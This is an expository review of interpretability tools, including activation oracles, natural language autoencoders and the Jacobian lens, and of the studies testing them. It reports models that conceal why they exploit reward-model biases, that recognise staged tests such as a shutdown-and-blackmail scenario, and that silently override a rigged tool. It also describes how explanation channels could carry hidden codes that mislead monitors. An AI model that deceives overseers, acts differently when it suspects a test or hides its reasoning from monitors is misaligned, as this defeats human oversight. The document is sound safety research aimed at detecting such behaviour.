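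Oracles have proved awkward to use on less tidy problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made things up when the researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle works out the nearby text from the activation and answers from that text, as anyone with the transcript could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly remedied the inventions by asking the same Taboo question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases passed the filter.

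The question itself is also a problem, because if a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using much information from the activation.

### How the round trip works

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from copies of the model they wanted to study:

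1. The original model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They scale it to length 1.
2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation z, usually four or five short paragraphs.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one where h was recorded. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ.
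4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error.

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.4 and the NLA's error was 0.12, the score would be 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately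 leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the style of the warm start. The final scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the score leaves out

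The loss rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor find the right activation, not for being readable or giving a true account of what the model is doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can pick out an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a nickname can pick out a person.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the verbalizer's words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Russian" wherever it would have written "French", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reconstructing the activation. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but every human reader would be misled.

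Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so a code hidden in the exact wording or order is unlikely. These tests would not reveal the swap in the example, though, because a paraphrase would keep the word "Russian". The warm start is the main reason to expect ordinary English, and a fairly good one. In early runs without it, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the scores rose.

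### From rabbit to mouse

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a sentence by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, in which an earlier Claude model had planned its rhyme at the line break. For Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's explanation at that point mentioned a rabbit many times. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted:

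Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then steered the model by adding this difference to its activation at the line break. Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

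The result is good evidence that the rabbit passages correspond to something the model uses. But the same explanation also contained a false statement that the prompt included the words "Wearing my white jacket". This statement was in both versions of the explanation, so most of its contribution cancelled in the subtraction. A successful edit supports only the parts of the explanation that it changes.

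A second experiment is evidence that steering does more than make a particular word, such as "mouse", more likely. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for a random odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with random vectors, although the researchers had not added a number to the text. However, the original tendency to give even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

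*VERS* (2026) turns the same step into a general method for steering a small reasoning model. It builds one direction from edited explanations and adds it at paragraph breaks, so neither half of the NLA has to run while the model generates text.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a message that mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the trigger, because the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the explanations kept mentioning the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

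The model's activations seemed to keep representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

It is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have led to this discovery. The discovery also did not depend on trusting the NLA, because the faulty examples could be inspected directly. In a similar case from the same audit, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the sum in advance and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this: features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than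 the tool's output did.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Some claims in NLA explanations cannot be checked against a training file. Developers test models in staged scenarios, and the results mean less if a model recognises that the scenario is staged. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Developers then see whether it resorts to blackmail. In a transcript where Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion, an NLA explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

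To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript. A grader counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 percent of transcripts were aware on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced a suspicion. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1 percent on real use of Claude.ai.

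The one-in-fifty rule makes these numbers sensitive to rare events. If the flags were spread evenly, about six flagged explanations in a thousand would produce the 26 percent. False alarms would add up just as quickly, so the low rate on real use is reassuring. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4 percent as a rough noise floor. Ten of 16 evaluations exceeded 5 percent, and in seven of those the model's output had never expressed any suspicion.

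Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- It was higher on evaluations than on real use.
- It rose when they steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered away.
- When Claude rewrote the test prompts to sound more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

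These checks support the measure but don't settle what it measures. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude and can recognise SWE-bench problems. If an activation encodes only a certain style of bug report, the verbalizer could identify the benchmark even though the original model had not. More realistic prompts would lower the score in that case too. The steering check is less open to this objection, but the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The check therefore shows that the NLA can detect such a direction when it is present, but it is weaker evidence about false alarms.

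The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare one test or condition with another.

### The auditing game

A game with a known answer gives a cleaner test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score an AI's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent then investigated Haiku and won if it discovered the common cause of these behaviors.

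Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent provoked one of the odd behaviours, ran the NLA over the reply and found an explanation that mentioned known reward-model biases.

That is a real improvement, but the agents still lost at least 85 percent of the games. The researchers also had some help from earlier work, which had located a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where they trained the NLA. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the general idea. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they found the invented paper almost at once, and the NLA didn't help.

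The winning sentences may also have come from what the verbalizer already knew, rather than from the activations. The NLA's training data did not include the Oxford documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned about them. The researchers say that NLA training drew out this latent knowledge. That is just as useful to an auditor as reading the knowledge from an activation, but it is much weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains. Auditors also can't count on the copy to help, since *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles trained from a model that already had a quirk rarely identified it.

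### What the explanations get wrong

The sentence about the white jacket was a confabulation, a plausible but false statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split explanations into claims about the input and check each against the text. General claims were true more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

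The researchers trust an explanation's themes more than its details. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since true claims recurred more often, and they look for confirmation by another method before believing anything important. They also tried deleting single claims to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the effect was too noisy to judge any one claim.

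The open NLAs that Anthropic released are less accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in these NLAs' explanations. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Yet a reader who saw only the explanations could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. An explanation with the wrong name still shows that the passage is about someone's real name, which is enough to rule out nine unrelated continuations. The count of unsupported claims would also include a correct statement about the model's processing if the text did not imply it.

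Training did not make false claims rarer in these experiments, even though true claims help reconstruction more. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs, and it rose as reconstruction improved in three open models that Lek and colleagues retrained. Zhang and Turner found the same with a small Qwen model, where the share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training.

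In their main experiment, they corrupted the warm start by asking Claude for summaries that were related to each text but entirely false, and trained a second NLA from those. After training, 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible, and its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the NLA with the uncorrupted warm start.

This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last token, scored 0.67. So on that model, an explanation could get nearly the full score from one paragraph, and the training signal barely rewarded accuracy in the others.

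When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space and was the same for every activation. A false detail can survive if it varies with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn which activations it goes with. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such cases in a released Qwen NLA, where the reconstruction depended on the wording of false statements. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of two released NLAs.

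### Reading the activation or guessing

A true sentence can also mislead if the verbalizer supplied it from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two older methods, one of them a forerunner of activation oracles. On standard factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the better method read activations and was right 64 percent of the time, the same as a Llama model that saw only the input text. Such tests cannot show that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

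They then trained a model on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. Both methods scored zero on questions about these people. When only the verbalizer had learned the biographies, the oracle-like method gave answers that matched them 12 to 45 percent of the time, although the model it was reading had never learned them. Some of this may be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained oracles did recover biographical facts that a model had been taught and that were absent from its prompt, so failure to recover such facts is not inevitable.

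*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a more favorable result for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With nearly every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it saw NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when it saw the text itself. The verbalizer had no access to the text, so the information must have come through the activations, and Qwen evidently does not report everything its activations contain when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the information the NLA recovered was hard to find in the text only for a weaker model.

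Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader reject false accounts. Each item had one true description of a conversation and several false versions with one or two claims changed. Scores run from 0 percent for chance to 100 percent for perfect accuracy, so if chance were 20 percent, a reader who got 30 percent correct would score 12.5 percent. An AI judge scored between 92 and 100 percent when it read the transcript, but when it read NLA explanations it scored 12 percent for a Qwen model and about 25 percent for a Gemma model. Explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, which is what the loss trains them to do.

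All of those accounts could be checked against the transcript, so an NLA is hardly needed for them. It would be most useful for questions about processing. Denamganaï tested whether an NLA could reveal if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and ran the model again without the hint to find out whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

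Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions, then a wrong option in the next. Their NLAs' ability to tell whether the square had caused a mistake stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, although the models and tasks differed. At least in that experiment, the activations contained information about function that the probe could read but the NLA's sentences omitted.

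### Attempts at more truthful explanations

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, using another model to judge them from the text. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges, but doing it only for the last 50 steps made checkable claims considerably more accurate with little loss elsewhere. It is unknown whether this improves claims that nobody can check, and a verbalizer could become more accurate about the text while still inventing the model's reasons.

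Some abilities kept improving with longer training in these experiments, but the NLAs became worse at revealing the techniques Qwen used to solve mathematics problems without writing out the steps, even as reconstruction improved.

Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor has to remove noise from an activation with the explanation's help. This rewards explanations for ruling out alternatives that an average would combine. The change limited the growth in false claims while keeping most of the gain in usefulness. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and a separate frozen model to answer questions about that text, so a researcher can inspect the reconstructed text.

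### Example texts that anyone can check

A method from November 2026 gives up describing activations altogether. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model that receives a direction v and writes a text x to activate it. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. The original model, left unchanged, reads the text, and the score is the closest match between v and the activation at any token t:

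score = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. No second network learns to interpret the text, so the network that writes it can't develop a private code with another network. Anyone with the original model can run it on the example and check whether the direction activates.

One test passage describes letters that stopped coming after a telegram, and a ration book in a drawer, but it never mentions war. From the activation at its last full stop, the MAEM generated "She didn't speak of the war after he didn't come back from it".

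The table compares the method with an NLA and with a search through 10 million tokens of ordinary text, all on Qwen3.6-27B. The figures are percentages of cases in which the output revealed the right concept.

| Method | Concept behind a steering vector | Unstated theme of a passage | Unstated step in a factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| NLA | 92.8 | 48.0 | 81.5 |
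| Text search | 61.4 | 8.8 | 31.5 |

The NLA was clearly better at naming unstated concepts, and its explanations were about four times as long. The MAEM also failed on 6.5 percent of the sparse autoencoder features tested, with none of 64 attempts producing a text that activated the feature. Failures were common for features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables. The MAEM's examples also resemble one another too closely. Descriptions based on them matched only 38 percent of new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on real text.

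The check shows that a text activates a direction. Like the texts used to name sparse autoencoder features, the examples don't show what later layers do with that direction. In one small test, the researchers had Qwen process a neutral sentence after an instruction to either focus on a topic or just mention it. The MAEM's examples named the topic 57 percent of the time after "mention" and 24 percent after "focus". The examples may have reflected which words were prominent in the prompt more than what the model was doing with them.

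## The Jacobian lens: a reading defined by its effect on what the model says

Probe labels, feature names and NLA sentences describe what an activation contains, and researchers then have to find out what the model does with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Every reading therefore identifies one effect on what the model says. They then tested whether the same directions had other roles, such as carrying the unspoken steps of a calculation.

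### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A transformer chooses its next token by multiplying the last layer's activation by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, multiplies an earlier layer's activation by the same matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and it often produces meaningless fragments in the first half of a model. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues called the method "often brittle" and trained a correction for each layer so that its readout would match the model's final prediction. The corrected readout predicts the output very well, which is a drawback for studying the steps that lead to it. Gurnee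 and colleagues tried the tuned lens on a question about a planet's colour, where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The top word was "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures an effect instead of training a predictor. A tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation, both at t and at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of those effects. It records how much each number in the final activation changes for each unit of change in each number of h. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on a thousand stretches of text, each 128 tokens long, and took the average:

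J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

An invented example shows why they average. Suppose a model knows only the words "spider" and "eight", and the two numbers in its final activation are the scores for those words. The first number of an earlier activation is high when the text is about a spider. In ordinary text, raising that number makes "spider" more likely. In a question about how many legs a spider has, raising it makes "eight" more likely. Writing each matrix with its "spider" row first and its "eight" row second, the Jacobians might be:

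ordinary text: [0.8, 0] and [0, 0.8]

question about legs: [0, 0] and [0.8, 0.8]

average, if three texts in four are ordinary: [0.6, 0] and [0.2, 0.8]

In the question about legs, the activation is (1, 0). The question's own Jacobian gives "spider" 0 and "eight" 0.8, which only repeats what the model is about to say. The average Jacobian gives "spider" 0.6 and "eight" 0.2, because this activation usually makes the model more inclined to say "spider" than "eight", even though it won't say "spider" here.

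Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, why a derivative does better than a fitted map. When a text is about basketball, the final layer also contains related ideas computed by later layers, and a regression learns to predict those too. An infinitesimal change doesn't trigger this extra computation, so the Jacobian stays closer to what the activation already contains. Nanda also points out that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions that count only the current token do only slightly better.

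### The J-space

The method gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so every activation equals some mixture of these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce, and the J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set. In every layer, this component accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

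Gurnee and colleagues base their larger hypothesis on global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small store that many of those systems can read. They propose that the J-space does a similar job in a language model. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

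### Swapping one word for another

Their main intervention exchanges two words and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Let V hold the J-lens vectors for the two words, and let c be the amounts of each in the activation h. Then

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", h′ contains 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby".

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was near the top of the J-lens list. When the researchers swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in the J-space, the model answered "rugby", so the J-space affects what the model says. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts it with a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it.

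That result is partly expected, because the researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's words, and they acknowledge that some link with verbal report follows from the construction. Silent reasoning is a harder test. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that a direction for saying "ant" will make later layers retrieve the number of legs an ant has. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the middle step for a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

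To check whether a direction outside the J-space would have worked just as well, the researchers derived directions for the same concepts from differences between average activations, without using the J-lens. They split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated both experiments with each part. The first column of figures shows how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and the second shows how often the new answer came first.

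| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the other direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only about 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the first set of directions and 10 to 15 percent in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. Lampinen and colleagues had found the same mismatch between size and importance in their small networks. The 28 percent in the third row shows that the remainder also has an effect. The last row suggests that it acts mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

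The researchers had to rule out a simpler explanation, that the vector for "spider" might partly overlap with the vector for "8", so that the swap introduces a new answer directly. If so, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier. Nanda finds this persuasive, though in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

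In arithmetic, the J-lens shows several steps in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it ranked 21 first about 71 percent of the way through Opus 4.5. The result of the multiplication, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments that did not use the lens gave the same depths.

### Using one concept for several questions

If many parts of the model use the same representation, editing it once should change the answers to many questions. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" while it processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

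The swap worked less consistently in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. It put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst, and failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly present in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there along directions that the vectors for number words miss. The experiment shows that some representations serve several uses, but with a success rate of about 40 percent at the original strength, the model may also reach the same answers in other ways.

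Another experiment tested whether a model can put a concept into the J-space on request. While Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting, an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits brought "orange" to the top of the list. An instruction to work out 3² − 2 brought up "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the concepts almost never appeared. An instruction to ignore a concept made it appear less often than an instruction to think about it, but more often than no instruction.

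"Control" may be too strong a word for some of these results, because just mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The arithmetic is better evidence of control, since the prompt contained neither nine nor seven.

### The same word with and without a role

The most informative experiment on how reading relates to function used Spanish passages. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task that depend on the language: naming it, answering a question about it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, and noticing whether the passage contains another language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four.

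They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model now said the passage was in French, and when asked for an author, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it went on writing fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence in the middle of the passage. The pattern held across eight passages. The model evidently gets information about the language by at least two routes, as the explainer *J-Space* puts it, and the swap disrupts only one. A reader who saw "Spanish" in the list could not have told which tasks depended on it.

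In another experiment, the length of a line appeared in the J-space only when the model was asked about it. Models track this length to determine where to break the line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the change moved the answer from F to S.

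To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. The removal affected ordinary text prediction much less than two-step reasoning, where accuracy fell almost to zero when they used the widest band. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage, but it did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

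Gurnee and colleagues describe the abilities that survive the ablation as automatic and those that suffer as flexible. This division is not entirely convincing. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, yet scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, also fell below Haiku's. Most of the tasks that survived involve choosing an option or copying from the text, while most of the others require the model to produce new words, so the ablation may partly have damaged open-ended writing. But the ablated model solved school mathematics problems much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, even though writing them out takes many more words. This suggests that the ablation also impaired reasoning.

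The researchers concede that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They also suggest that a task could be defined as "automatic" if the model can still do it after the J-space is removed. The claim that automatic tasks survive the removal would then be true by definition, and the evidence would be whether the resulting list of tasks makes sense.

### Removing the signs of a test

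Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. They used the blackmail scenario from the NLA studies. As Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario's emails, the J-lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

They collected 28 tokens of this last kind, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock", and removed their J-lens directions at every position in the layers where the J-space is active. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most of the other runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspecting a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

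Nanda is wary of this result. The ablation makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and a model that hasn't written them may reason differently afterwards. The experiment would then have changed behaviour through the text rather than through a silent belief. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even in the runs where it voiced no suspicion. At the rate seen after the ablation, about four of those roughly 52 runs should have ended in blackmail. This supports a silent effect, though the numbers are small and the runs come from only six prompts. The published comparison is also with unaltered runs, so it doesn't show how much blackmail would follow from deleting 28 unrelated directions.

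In another audit, the researchers applied the J-lens to a model that, like the one in the NLA auditing game, secretly exploited supposed biases in reward models. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in an ordinary version of the model, and the logit lens showed neither in the altered one. Nanda is impressed by this as a source of hypotheses but considers the lens less useful for confirming them, and suspects that training a model on one narrow subject may keep that subject unusually active. A commenter on the review tested whether a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when the model silently follows a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand.

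The researchers also used their account to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it works without interruption. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, where an agent had planted a software bug and the model had to summarise the work, the training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but the same removal left the original model's score at 0.25. In a second test, which involved deceptive role-play, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.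 Nanda regards this as weak support for the J-space in particular, since other theories could have suggested the same training.

### How much function the reviewers accepted

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They accept that the swaps show information becoming available for flexible use, but are less satisfied with the explanation of how it enters the J-space. They argue that in the brain, a stimulus either enters the workspace or doesn't, with a sudden jump in activity at the threshold.

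Gurnee and colleagues responded with an experiment on ambiguous words, in which they blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country's activation as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other's. Dehaene and Naccache added the result to their commentary but kept the heading in which they wrote that this property "remains to be fully demonstrated".

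The representation of a single word can play different roles in different layers. In one test, a model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in later layers made the word less likely under both instructions. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when told to name a different country, the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Suppressing the word therefore depends on its representation in the earlier layers. The J-lens lists "France" in both the earlier and later layers, despite these different roles.

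In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, call the findings highly significant but are uncertain about parts of the case for a functional workspace. Nanda accepts the central claim that models have a shared store of intermediate results, and describes the J-lens as one imperfect way to access it. He says the J-lens is clearly a tool for finding the variables a model stores, not the algorithm that computes them. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

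### Where the lens fails

The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. The list also doesn't show how its words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model counting a spider's legs or from one reading about eight spiders. People can't make sense of some lists at all.

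The lens also has two mathematical limits. A Jacobian describes the effect of a very small change, and because the network is not linear, a large change may have a different effect from the one the lens predicts. The second limit is that the average describes only what a direction usually does. In the invented example, "spider" came first because of the three ordinary texts, regardless of what the model was doing with it in the fourth. With the real Spanish passages, the reading was causal on average, but the researchers still needed the swap to find out whether the model was using it in a particular task.

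The method also seems to depend on the model. Nanda and two students reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 texts. But *J-Lens*, a post on a failed replication, reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. One of its measures, the rank of the correct answer, is not a fair test, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the output. However, the post reports that the J-lens also lost on a second task, which it should win according to the theory. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and nobody has established how large a model must be to have a J-space.

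The J-lens readouts from roughly the first third of Claude's layers were mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not say whether those layers lack verbal content or the lens fails to detect it. *R-Lens* (2026) provides evidence that the lens fails to detect it. The paper describes a lens that treats some quantities, such as the divisor in each normalisation step, as constants when computing the derivatives, to stop errors building up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this R-lens listed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first listed it at layer 14. Removing the R-lens directions for such intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions in nearly every model, though the test used only 30 questions. The R-lens had no advantage in reading concepts from the smallest models.

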